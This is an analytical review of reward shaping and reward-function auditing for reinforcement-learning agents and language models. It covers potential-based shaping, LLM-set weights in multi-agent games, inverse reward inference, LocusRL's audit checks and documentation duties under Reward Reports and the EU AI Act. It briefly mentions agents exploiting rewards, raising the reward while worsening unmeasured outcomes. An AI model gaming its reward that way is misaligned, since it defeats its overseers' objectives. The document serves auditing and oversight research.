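A small route-finding problem shows the difference between a potential and an ordinary penalty. An agent earns 10 for reaching a goal, and γ is 0.9. The short route passes through a crowded spot on its first step and reaches the goal in three steps, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The clear route takes five steps, for a return of 0.6561 × 10 = 6.561. Someone asks the agent to avoid crowding, and a language model outputs a weight w in response.

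Suppose the weight w defines a potential of −w at the crowded spot and 0 everywhere else. Entering the spot gives a reward of −0.9w, and leaving it gives w, which is worth 0.9w after discounting, so the two cancel. If w is instead a plain penalty for entering the spot, nothing offsets it, and the clear route becomes better once w exceeds 8.1 − 6.561 = 1.539.

| Weight w | Short route with a potential | Short route with a plain penalty | Clear route |
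|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.561 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.561 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 6.561 |

### Steering and the guarantee

Keddouri and colleagues want operators to be able to adapt a team to "shifting human objectives", for example by moving the emphasis from speed to safety, and they call reward shaping the natural way to do this. They also want the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. These aims conflict where the guarantee holds. An instruction can then change how the agents learn but not which policy is best, so the person who wrote the base reward still sets the objective.

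Conversely, if an instruction changes which policy is best, then either the added term was not a valid potential or one of the proof's conditions has failed. This follows from the algebra, so choosing better features or using a better language model would not change it.

There is a small exception when several policies tie for best under the base reward. Shaping can't break the tie, but it can affect which of the tied policies the agents find. An operator might get more spacing this way without hurting task performance. In the route problem, though, the two routes differ by 1.539 under the base reward, and an operator willing to accept that loss to avoid the crowd has to change the base reward. An engineer could allow this within limits, for instance by adding a plain penalty that the operator can set between 0 and 3. This would give the operator real influence, but the engineer would be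 deliberately giving up the guarantee.

The proof assumes endless runs, perfect learning and a potential that never changes, and real training has none of these. Each departure from these assumptions gives an instruction some way to affect behaviour, but the effect is rarely the one the operator asked for.

### Runs that end

In a finite run, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. The agent's actions affect the final state s_N and therefore this term, so the term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the final step gives 100 + 10γ at the first and 1,000γ at the second, so the agent prefers the second state, despite its zero reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or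 about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a run stops, even if it stops because time is up. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. Grześ's own earlier remedy, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because it leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state instead.

Simple Spread stops after 25 steps, and Keddouri and colleagues train with γ = 0.99. If a program left the final potential in place, about 78% of it would remain in the return. With a weight of 5 and a potential that falls by 5 when agents crowd together, a team that was crowded at the last step would lose about 3.9. A team that was crowded at step 12 but had separated by the end would lose nothing. The program would therefore change the objective, but only by penalizing crowding at the last step, which is not what "avoid collisions"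 means.

Adding the same number to the reward at every step can change the best policy when runs end at different times. In the route problem, a bonus of 2 per step raises the short route to 13.52 and the clear route to 14.75, because the longer route collects the bonus two more times. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant bonus is equivalent to a constant potential except at the end of a run, where the potential has to return to zero. In Simple Spread, all runs are equally long, so a constant bonus would not change the best policy.

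### Agents that learn imperfectly

The guarantee describes the best policy, which agents often don't find. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent makes the same updates throughout training either way. In the route problem, "avoid crowding" therefore amounts to a low initial estimate for the crowded spot, which experience later corrects.

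How long the correction takes can depend on details unrelated to the instruction. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, which scores each square by the return the best policy would earn from it. The agent soon learned a good route when its starting estimates were 0, but had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1, although the best policy was the same in all three cases. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of a run can repair such a mismatch between the starting estimates and the potential, without changing which states the potential favours.

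They also show that a smoothly varying potential always gives some rewards with the wrong sign. In the example where Φ is minus the distance left, an agent that moves from 1.0 away to 1.1 away receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1.1) + 1.0 = 0.01. Rewards on later steps cancel this, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned about them.

So an instruction might well influence a partly trained team. In the route problem with w = 5, the first visit to the crowded spot lowers the agent's reward by 4.5, and until the agent has learned that later reward offsets this loss, the potential looks like a plain penalty. If training stopped early enough, the agent might stay on the clear route. But an operator who relied on this effect would be relying on poor training, and the effect should fade as training improves. Its strength at any stage of training can't be determined from the weights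 alone.

Because learning is imperfect, designers may also have good reason to give an agent a reward that differs from their own objective. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* defines the optimal reward problem as choosing the agent's reward so that the resulting behaviour scores highest on the designer's reward. Someone who reads the agent's weights as a statement of what the designer wanted could therefore be wrong even if the designer made no mistakes.

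### Weights that change

The cancellation in the proof requires each state's potential to be the same when the agent enters and when it leaves. Suppose the weight on crowding is 5 when the agent enters the crowded spot and 0 when it leaves. The agent receives a penalty of 4.5 on entry but no offsetting bonus on exit, so the short route returns 3.6 and the clear route is now better. If the weight instead rises from 0 to 5 while the agent is in the spot, the agent receives the bonus without the earlier penalty, and the short route returns 12.6.

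Keddouri and colleagues derive the general formula for this leftover amount and list it first among the reasons frequent weight changes harm training. But in their experiments, the weights changed only between runs. Within each run the potential was constant, so the penalties and compensating rewards still cancelled, apart from any potential left at the end. The harm more likely comes from the replay buffer, which mixes penalties from old runs with compensating rewards from new ones. If the old runs subtracted 4.5 for entering the crowded spot and the new ones add nothing back, the agent learns from a route whose penalties and rewards don't cancel, although no single run had this imbalance.

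One version of shaping allows the potential to change. It adjusts the reward by a state's potential when the agent arrives, records that amount, and reverses it when the agent leaves, even if the weights have changed in between. *Calculus on MDPs* derives this extension from the same mathematics as the fixed version. This version preserves the best policy as long as the agent learns from fresh experience. An operator can't use it to steer the agent by changing the weights, because every adjustment is still reversed.

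### Many rewards for one behaviour

An auditor may have no weights to read and have to infer the reward from the agents' behavior, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because, by the invariance proof, adding a potential never changes the best policy. Watching an agent follow that policy therefore can't reveal whether a potential was added or how large it is.

An observer who sees the agent in the route problem take the short route can't tell exactly what its reward is. The reward might be 10 for the goal and nothing else. It might also include a potential of any size at the crowded spot, or a plain penalty of up to 1.539 for entering it. All the numbers might be twice as large. Rewards that produce the same behaviour in this layout can produce different behaviour in another. If the clear route is shortened to four steps, it returns 7.29. An agent with a plain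 penalty of 1 switches to it, because the short route returns only 7.1, while an agent without the penalty keeps taking the short route.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much about the reward different kinds of evidence leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts.

| What the observer has | What could still differ between rewards that fit |
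|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Anything that keeps those actions best |
| Choices by an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | A potential, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Preferences between gambles over whole runs | The overall scale, a potential that is equal at all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never occur |
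| Comparisons between parts of runs, with occasional mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps only |

Mistakes seem to improve the evidence in the last row because people in this model make more of them when two options are close in value, so the mistake rate shows how large the difference is. Error-free comparisons show only which option is better. This depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably don't.

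Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to train an agent for the same environment, since most of the rewards that fit would lead to the same best policy. It matters a great deal when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of evidence, a reward can fit perfectly in one environment and take any values wherever the next environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

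Even weights that a person chose deliberately are evidence of what they want only in the situations they tested. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopper, Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on price and stops until her software picks the right flight, a $7 daytime flight without stops. No overnight flight ranked first during her tests, so she didn't notice that she had forgotten to penalize them. The next time, the software buys an overnight flight. An auditor who read Alice's weights would find nothing about overnight flights and might conclude that she doesn't mind them.

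Their solution is to ask Alice to choose between rewards that all pick imperfect flights. In one question, both rewards ignore stops, but one would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that avoiding the night is worth more than $2 to her. In another version, the program fixes most of the weights and asks her to set the remaining few, so she can see the effect of each. In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions like these led to better choices in new situations than inference from a single chosen reward. A formula generated the answers, so the experiments don't show whether real shoppers would find the questions easy.

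Shaping can make a reward hard to understand even when it is available for inspection. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) took a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and shaped it with a potential based on distance. This produced an equivalent reward with nonzero values all over the grid, and a reader would struggle to find the goal. Their program then searched for another potential that would bring as many values as possible close to zero, and it recovered something close to the original reward. When they tried this on rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations, a lot of noise remained. They think the noise that no potential could remove probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, which would make it useful to an auditor. They also warn that two equivalent rewards can produce different agents, since one may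 be harder to learn from.

### A range of objectives instead of one

If many rewards fit the same behaviour, an audit should report all the plausible ones. In the route problem, for example, an agent that takes the short route when the clear route takes five steps, but the clear route when it takes four, must have a plain penalty between 0.81 and 1.539, assuming the goal is worth 10. That range is more informative than a best guess of 1.2 because it shows what further evidence would be worth collecting.

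Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply this idea to language models. They gave each model a known objective so that they could check the inferred reward against it. They trained an "expert" version of an ordinary model to avoid toxic text, using a separate toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The original and expert versions then each continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The auditing program received pairs of continuations and had to infer a reward that usually scored the expert's continuation higher.

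The inferred reward is a weighted sum, R = w · φ, where φ is a list of numbers that the language model computes internally for a piece of text. The chance that the expert's continuation is better depends on the gap between the two continuations' rewards, as in the formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used for answers that may contain mistakes. The program starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight and updates it to fit the pairs, so every weight ends up with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. It works through the data in five rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one.

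With the model Llama-3.2-1B, the range of plausible weights shrank over the five rounds, and the final reward ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly. A version with only one round did about as well, at 76.0%, but left a far wider range. The narrowing is less clear evidence that the rounds resolve ambiguity than Bou and colleagues suggest, because in an exact calculation of this kind, splitting the same data into five parts does not change the result. If both versions saw the same pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the method's approximations. If the single round saw fewer pairs, more data would have narrowed the range anyway.

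Overlapping features are a particular problem for these margins. When two features rise and fall together, the evidence determines the sum of their weights but barely constrains each one individually. The program stores a separate margin for each weight, so it can't represent "one of these is large, but it is unclear which". Approximations of this type usually make the margins too narrow in such cases, which is a serious fault in a method meant to report uncertainty accurately.

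Training on the inferred rewards gives stronger evidence. Bou and colleagues trained the original model using the average weights from each round. With the first round's weights, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. An auditor who stopped after one round with a single best estimate would have had a reward that separated the pairs reasonably well but failed when used for training.

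They also tested whether the margins could expose misleading cues by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The reward's uncertainty separated affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. Uncertainty also correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual a text was compared with the training data. Most of that correlation probably follows from the arithmetic. In a weighted sum with uncertain weights, larger feature values produce larger uncertainty, and unusual texts have larger feature values. Checking the uncertainty is a good way to find texts for which the inferred reward shouldn't be trusted, but it can't show what the model's objective is for those texts.

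For now, the method can do considerably less than verify what language models are truly trying to achieve, which is how Bou and colleagues describe its purpose. The features are internal numbers without names, so a person can't read the weights as they could read "collisions: 5". The method treats each continuation as a single step, which avoids the ambiguity about potentials but leaves out any objective that a model would pursue over many steps. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The evidence consists of differences between two versions of one model, so any aim that both versions share cancels out, and the audit would miss it just as Alice's weights missed overnight flights.

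## What an audit of frozen weights can reveal

In the system that Keddouri and colleagues built for Simple Spread, the weights belong to named features, unlike those that Bou and colleagues inferred, so a person can at least read the list. Even after the list stops changing, it gives an auditor much less than a full account of what the agents will do, partly because "frozen" can describe three different parts of the system.

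### What exactly is frozen

A frozen language model has stopped learning. An auditor with a copy of it can enter the same instruction again and check whether it returns the same weights, or reword the instruction and see what changes. But Keddouri and colleagues ran their model at a low but nonzero temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are), so the same instruction can produce slightly different weights.

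A frozen weight vector is a list of numbers that stays the same throughout training or a stated part of it. An auditor who has this list and the feature code can recalculate the shaping reward for any recorded run and compare the emphasis on each feature with the instruction.

A frozen policy no longer learns, so the agents respond to the same observations in the same way every time. The reward no longer affects what they do, because they needed it only for learning. An auditor can run the agents repeatedly and count successes and collisions.

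Any of these can stay fixed while the others change. In Keddouri and colleagues' experiments, the language model was frozen throughout, even when it generated new reward weights before each of 100,000 training runs. A developer could truthfully call such a model frozen even if the objective changed every few seconds.

### Ten instructions, one behaviour

Keddouri and colleagues took a trained Simple Spread team, froze its policy, and gave the language model ten instructions about speed, safety and coordination. The model turned each instruction into a set of weights, and the researchers ran the team 100 times with each set. For every instruction, the agents covered all the landmarks in 85% of runs, with a collision rate of 0.22 and an average base reward of −31.74. Only the total that included the shaping reward differed, ranging from −31.20 to −30.43.

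This outcome was certain in advance, because a frozen policy can respond to an instruction only if it can see it, and these agents couldn't. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a test of scoring, not of adaptation. Still, an operator who typed "avoid collisions" and saw the score rise might well think the agents had become more careful.

The researchers also take the different totals as confirmation that the ten weight vectors differ in meaning, but the totals show only that the numbers differ. Doubling every weight would also change the total without changing the emphasis. Because rewards from a fixed potential mostly cancel over a run, the totals depend mainly on where the agents started and finished, and very little on whether they got in each other's way in between. Comparing each weight vector with its instruction would be a better test.

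### Retraining on a new instruction

Next, Keddouri and colleagues fixed the weights for one of three instructions and trained the policy for 5,000 more runs, starting from the same trained team. The table gives three of the five weights for each instruction, as the paper does, and the share of test runs in which the team covered all the landmarks.

| Instruction | Each agent's closeness to a landmark | Team coverage | Collisions | Success before | Success after |
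|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush to landmark | 5 | 0 | 1 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| Team coordination | 1 | 5 | 2 | 80.0% | 0.0% |

Under "team coordination", the team stopped succeeding altogether, and nobody could have predicted this from the weights. The largest weight was on covering the landmarks, which is what the success rate measures, and the base reward still favoured covering them. A fixed potential also shouldn't change the best policy.

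Keddouri and colleagues conclude that changing the reward late in training destabilizes the learner. They recommend that people influence a trained team through explanations and human override instead of retraining it. That may be good advice, but the experiment supports it only weakly because they report no comparison in which a team trained for another 5,000 runs on its old weights. The damage may have come from restarting training at all. For example, if the replay buffer started out empty, the agents would have learned from a small and unrepresentative set of recent runs. All three teams failed almost identically despite having very different weights, which suggests a shared cause.

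### Weights that change during training

In their main experiments, Keddouri and colleagues tested how often the weights can safely change while a team is still learning. They trained teams on three games: Simple Spread, the foraging game, and a StarCraft battle between two squads of three marines. They compared no shaping, new weights before every run, weights frozen within each phase of training, and smoothed weights, where each new vector counts for 0.2. Each figure is the average percentage of successful test runs over five repeats, with its standard deviation.

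| Training condition | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| New weights before every run | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Weights frozen within each phase | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

On Simple Spread, reissuing the weights before every run made all five teams perform poorly, with success rates from 11.7% to 18.0%. Freezing the weights and smoothing them both worked better than no shaping, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose the most extreme schedule and say that no existing system updates its weights this often. The weights could change either because the researchers scheduled new instructions during training or because the language model answered the same instruction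 slightly differently each time.

Their main explanation for the collapse is that the replay buffer contained stale reward labels. The program couldn't update these rewards when the weights changed because it hadn't saved the base reward and feature values used to calculate them. The agents learned from 32 stored runs at a time, and when the weights changed before every run, each of those runs could have rewards based on a different weight vector. When the weights stay frozen for a whole phase, the labels are consistent again once 5,000 new runs have refilled the buffer.

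This mechanism is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the foraging teams learned from equally stale labels and succeeded in 95% of test runs. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each team did without shaping. The foraging agents hardly ever earned a reward on their own, so even inconsistent hints helped a lot. The Simple Spread agents already had a useful reward to learn from, which the inconsistent hints could disrupt, and the StarCraft agents had almost nothing left to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers tested only one game of each kind, and they acknowledge that the games also differ in how often the base reward arrives, how long a run lasts and what sort of teamwork they require.

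The learning algorithm also seems to matter. The results in the table come from QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates through a small neural network. In a smaller set of experiments with VDN, which adds the estimates, Simple Spread teams with constantly changing weights succeeded in 75.2% of runs, compared with 80.0% for teams without shaping. VDN also learns from a replay buffer, so its labels were just as stale, but they did little harm.

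The success of smoothing is puzzling too. After the model settles on a new weight vector, about nine tenths of the change takes effect within ten runs, so the buffer contains much the same mixture of old and new labels as it would without smoothing. Smoothing mainly reduces random variation between one answer and the next, to about a third of its usual size if each answer varies independently. It would be surprising if that variation alone caused a drop of 59 percentage points, since the whole shaping reward is only about 5% as large as the base reward.

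Keddouri and colleagues also tried several degrees of smoothing, with one training run each. Final success was 86.0% when a new vector counted for 0.2, 85.0% at 0.5, where the weights change faster, and 42.0% at 0.1, where they change more slowly. Single runs can mislead, but these results don't support the idea that slower changes are always safer. The researchers picked 0.2 from this trial on the same game, so the final figure for smoothing may be slightly too high.

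They acknowledge that they haven't measured how much each mechanism contributes, and suggest varying the buffer size and the frequency of updates. A more direct test would be for the program to save the base reward and the five feature values for each step, then recalculate the reward with the current weights whenever the agents learn from it. If the collapse disappeared, stale labels would be the cause. The same data would let an auditor score any old run under any weight vector.

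Keddouri and colleagues did not compare the language model's weights with hand-set ones, and that comparison matters even more for an audit. On the present evidence, five equal weights might do as well as any the model produced. The success rates therefore show that shaping with these features can help, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the model understood the instructions. Another useful comparison would be a team trained on weights for a different instruction. If it did equally well, a team's success would not be evidence that the model had translated its instruction faithfully.

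### What the weights show

Reading the weights is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a misunderstanding before anybody spends time on training. For "rush to landmark", the model put 5 on each agent's closeness to a landmark and 0 on coverage by the team. It apparently took the instruction to be about individual progress. Someone who wanted the agents to spread out quickly over all three landmarks could object straight away, since nothing in those two weights discourages all three agents from rushing to the same one. (The base reward does discourage it, which is another reason to read the two together.)

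An auditor who sees the whole weight vector can spot an omission just as easily. The paper's table leaves out the weights for spacing and speed, so a reader can't check whether "rush" raised the weight on speed, the feature the word most obviously refers to.

A history of the weights would show what the final list alone cannot: whether the model gave different weights for the same instruction, and whether an instruction about one thing also changed something else. If an operator asked for more speed and the collision weight dropped from 5 to 1, the operator might want to know before the agents trained on the new weights. The drop might be a reasonable reading of the request, but it is also a safety decision that the operator never explicitly made.

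The feature names need checking separately from the weights. Keddouri and colleagues call one feature "formation", but it measures how far apart the agents are. Suppose an operator asks the team to "keep a tight formation" and the model responds with a weight of 5 on formation. The list of weights would seem to match the request, but the shaping reward would favour spreading out. Similarly, the collision feature is supposed to lower the potential when agents crowd together. If a programmer left out the minus sign, a weight of 5 on "collision avoidance" would reward crowding, and the list of weights would look the same.

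Faults like these are easy to find by running the feature code on a few positions with obvious answers. An auditor could place three agents in a heap, then in three corners, and check that the collision and formation features rise or fall as expected. This takes minutes and requires no training. It would catch both faults described here, but it could miss a feature that is right in simple positions but wrong in unusual ones.

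An auditor can't tell whether a policy follows its features and weights just by confirming that the features are correct and the weights sensible. The frozen team behaved identically under all ten instructions, and the retrained teams failed under all three. The auditor has to watch the agents or measure their behaviour to find out what they do.

### From the score to the move

Even when a reward is readable, something can go wrong at several points between it and the agent's action. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) propose five checks: what the reward means, whether it reaches the learner, what objective the program actually optimizes, which action it carries out, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They applied the checks mainly to their own experiments with Connect Four, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four.

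Before training, a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, rated possible moves in thousands of positions. A program stored 9,954 of these ratings in a fixed file and added them to the reward for winning. The players trained on this reward were either small neural networks or copies of another language model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Like a frozen weight vector, the stored ratings are convenient to audit because they never change and anyone can read them.

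#### Reward meaning

All 9,954 ratings passed the checks for missing or corrupted data. Luan and colleagues then compared the ratings with a set of tactical rules and found that only 79.79% had the right sign, such as positive for a useful block and negative for a blunder. Of 3,444 avoidable mistakes, 556 had a positive rating.

The rules also wrongly counted a move as a successful block if it filled a column where the opponent was about to win, even when the opponent could still win elsewhere. A person noticed the error while reviewing ten cases by hand. Correcting it moved 525 ratings to a different category but barely changed overall agreement. An auditor who assumes the rules are correct can mistake an error in the rules for an error in the reward.

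#### Delivery to the learner

A player received a rating only if the file contained that exact position, move and player. For the small networks, this happened in 34.23% of lookups during the first set of training runs, and for the Qwen players in 42.85%. In an earlier experiment with another model's ratings, only 0.93% of lookups produced a nonzero reward. An auditor could have checked the ratings in that file at length and learned little about why the players behaved as they did.

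#### Objective actually optimized

The Qwen players learned from the moves of a simple program that acted as a teacher. The training method was described as making the teacher's moves more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one, but the logs don't match that description. In one batch of lost games, the description implied a weight of −1.70 on the teacher's moves, but the logged figures gave +0.25. All 1,400 logged values in the second set of training runs were positive, between 0.25 and 1.25, so the players were apparently learning to copy the teacher even when it lost, only less strongly. Luan and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how training turned results into weights, but they could rule out the method they had originally described.

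#### Action executed

In one position, a Qwen player could win immediately in either of two columns. Instead, it proposed a column that was already full and used up its three attempts, so the program chose a legal move for it. That move didn't win, and the player later lost. Checking that every move was legal would not have caught this. Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded games and confirmed that 20 losses would have been wins if the fallback rule had taken an immediate win. All 20 involved the same board, so the change repairs a single fault.

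#### Validity of the evidence

In the first set of experiments, Qwen players trained with the ratings won 65 of 180 games, and those trained without them won 75. All ten extra losses came from one of the three training runs and followed the same sequence of moves, so the difference was mostly a single game counted ten times. It would be very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002) only if the losses were independent. In the other two runs, the players won equally often with and without the ratings. Seven further training runs produced two improvements, two declines and three ties.

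#### Reversing the reward

In another experiment, Luan and colleagues tested whether a reward influences learning at all. They trained some players on the game's result alone, some with an added reward for good tactics, and some with the sign of that reward reversed. Fixed tactical rules, not a language model, generated the added reward. Each condition had three training runs and 180 test games.

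| Reward during training | Games won |
|---|---|
| Result only | 57.2% |
| Result plus tactical reward | 46.7% |
| Result plus reversed tactical reward | 2.8% |

Reversing the sign of the tactical reward ruined the players in all three training runs, so the reward clearly affected what they learned. But players trained with the correct sign did worse than players trained on results alone in two runs and equally well in the third. Three runs are too few to conclude that the tactical reward does harm, but they do show that a reward can affect training without improving play.

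The result of this test depends on how long the players train. In an earlier version with only five updates, players with the reversed reward won 38.7% of their games and players with the normal one won 37.3%. An auditor who stopped there would have concluded that the sign made no difference. The test is also less informative for the shaping that Keddouri and colleagues use. A fixed potential preserves the best policy whatever its sign, so reversing it could show how much the agents depend on the hints while learning, but not what they should eventually do.

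Reading the weights completes only part of the first check for the Simple Spread team, because the auditor must also test the features. Stale labels are a delivery failure because the agents receive a reward that no longer matches the current weights. The missing comparison with hand-set weights is a problem with the evidence. The checks are most useful as a list of places to look for faults, since Luan and colleagues have not measured how often the checks miss faults or raise false alarms on new systems, and a person still has to decide what each part is supposed to do.

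### The record an auditor needs

An auditor can make these checks only if the developers have kept the necessary records. For a reward that starts as an instruction, this means at least the instruction, the version of the language model, the feature code, the history of the weights, and tests of the agents' behaviour.

The instruction should be recorded in the person's exact words, with the date and the person's name or role. Adding that person's ranking of a few sample runs would help, because the same words can fit several weight vectors. Without the ranking, an auditor would have to infer what the person wanted, as the language model did.

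A model's name isn't enough to identify it. For each rating, Luan and colleagues saved the provider, the model, a fingerprint of the prompt, the full reply, the score the program extracted from it, the number of retries and the time. They could not save the model's exact revision because it wasn't available through the provider's interface, so nobody can be sure of reaching the same model again. Keddouri and colleagues used a model with public weights that takes up less than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a developer can keep a copy.

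The feature code should come with its units, its limits and its results on the simple test positions. The weight history should contain both the vector the model returned and the one the program used. These differ under smoothing, so an auditor who saw only the model's answers would calculate the wrong rewards. A new vector for each of 100,000 runs adds up to half a million numbers, which are easy to store but too many to read. The program should therefore flag large changes, especially when the instruction has stayed the same.

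Logs should also show what happened, not only what was planned. For the first set of Qwen players, Luan and colleagues have a configuration file that specifies ten training updates, but not the logs that would show how many took place. Behaviour tests should identify the frozen policy, count separate training runs and repeated games correctly, and include measures that are not part of the reward, since agents may increase the reward while worsening something it leaves out.

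Much of this resembles an older proposal for Reward Reports, which describe what a system optimizes and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) introduced them as a companion to existing documents about models and datasets. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) set out a full template and filled it in for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. In each report, developers explain how they measured and scaled the parts of the reward, list known ways agents have exploited similar rewards, and name measures that they monitor but keep out of the reward.

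The template also has a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider its main difference from other machine learning documentation. Each entry records what changed and why. Developers also state in advance what would trigger a new review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. They also describe how people can contest the system's decisions. A weight history has no equivalent of these, so an auditor with only that history might find a fault that nobody has to correct.

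The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its various parameters. It doesn't mention reward functions. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, describing the features and weights seems a natural way to meet the requirement, but a regulator might accept something much more general. The table compares the proposed record with both.

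| Part of the record | Reward Reports | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The system's goal and scope, but not the literal instruction | Intended purpose, main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Model version | No specific question, though developers must explain how they engineered the reward | Pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used them, plus software versions |
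| Feature code | How developers measure each part of the reward, and when the measurement is valid | General logic of the algorithms and relevance of the parameters |
| Weight history | Changelog with reasons | Relevant changes during the system's lifetime, including changes planned in advance |
| Behaviour tests | Results, known failures and measures outside the reward | Test logs and reports, with dates and signatures |

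Neither document specifically calls for the words a person typed or the weights a model returned. A provider could describe a system's purpose accurately and still leave an auditor unable to check the translation from words to weights. Annex IV is stronger on responsibility because it requires someone to sign the test reports.

The duty does not apply yet. A European Union amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 set the starting date at December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August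 2, 2030. It is not obvious whether a new weight vector would count as a significant design change, and the answer could matter a great deal for a system that takes its objectives from typed instructions.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Either way, the documentation is meant to let national authorities and product certification bodies assess whether a system complies. The Act does not require providers to give the documentation to the operator who typed the instruction or to the people the system affects, who may be the first to notice that the weights don't reflect what anyone meant.

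## Whether people can read a reward function

A complete record is of little use to an auditor who can't understand it. Su et al. and Keddouri et al. disagree about which form of reward function is easiest for people to read, and neither group has tested its view on readers.

### Words, weights or code

Su and colleagues argue that a misbehaving team is far easier to debug when its objective is the sentence "minimize delivery time while avoiding collisions" than when it is a set of "opaque weight vectors", and that stakeholders can review and approve the sentence. Keddouri and colleagues prefer to use five weights, each belonging to a named feature, and consider free-form reward code harder to audit.

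These views conflict less than they seem to. A list of five numbers is opaque unless each one is labeled, as in "collisions: 5." A manager who approves the delivery sentence still hasn't seen the reward code that a language model writes from it. A reviewer needs the sentence to know what the person asked for, and the weights to check whether the model translated that request correctly.

Su and colleagues propose an experiment with 60 people: 20 machine learning researchers, 20 software engineers and 20 experts in the application, such as logistics managers. Each would read about 20 lines of Python for one task and about two sentences for another. They would then predict what the agents do in five new situations, find the cause of a fault in a video and suggest a correction. Su and colleagues expect the sentences to work better, especially for people outside machine learning.

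The design doesn't include weight vectors, so it couldn't settle the disagreement with Keddouri and colleagues. It would also need some rewards that were translated incorrectly from their sentences. If every translation were faithful, readers could predict well by trusting the sentence, which an auditor shouldn't do.

Predicting what an agent will do is also harder than understanding what its reward function rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, a reader can easily see that a function rewards the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, without realizing that the agent may therefore never eat.

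*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a reason to read rewards anyway. As agents become more capable, their methods may become harder to follow while their objectives remain fairly simple. The paper borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. However, the visitor already knows the destination, while someone reading a faulty reward has to work out from the reward itself what outcome the agent will pursue.

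### A score for agreement

Muslimani and colleagues offer readers some help in the form of a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of behaviours, and a program ranks the same set by average return under the reward. The score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for ties:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

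Suppose a person ranks three behaviours from the driving example, from best to worst, as a safe trip, staying parked, and driving that crashes on one trip in ten. A safe trip returns 10 and parking returns 0, so the score depends on the penalty for a crash.

| Cost of a crash | Average return of the risky driver | Same order (P) | Opposite order (Q) | Tied by the reward (X) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
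| 50 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
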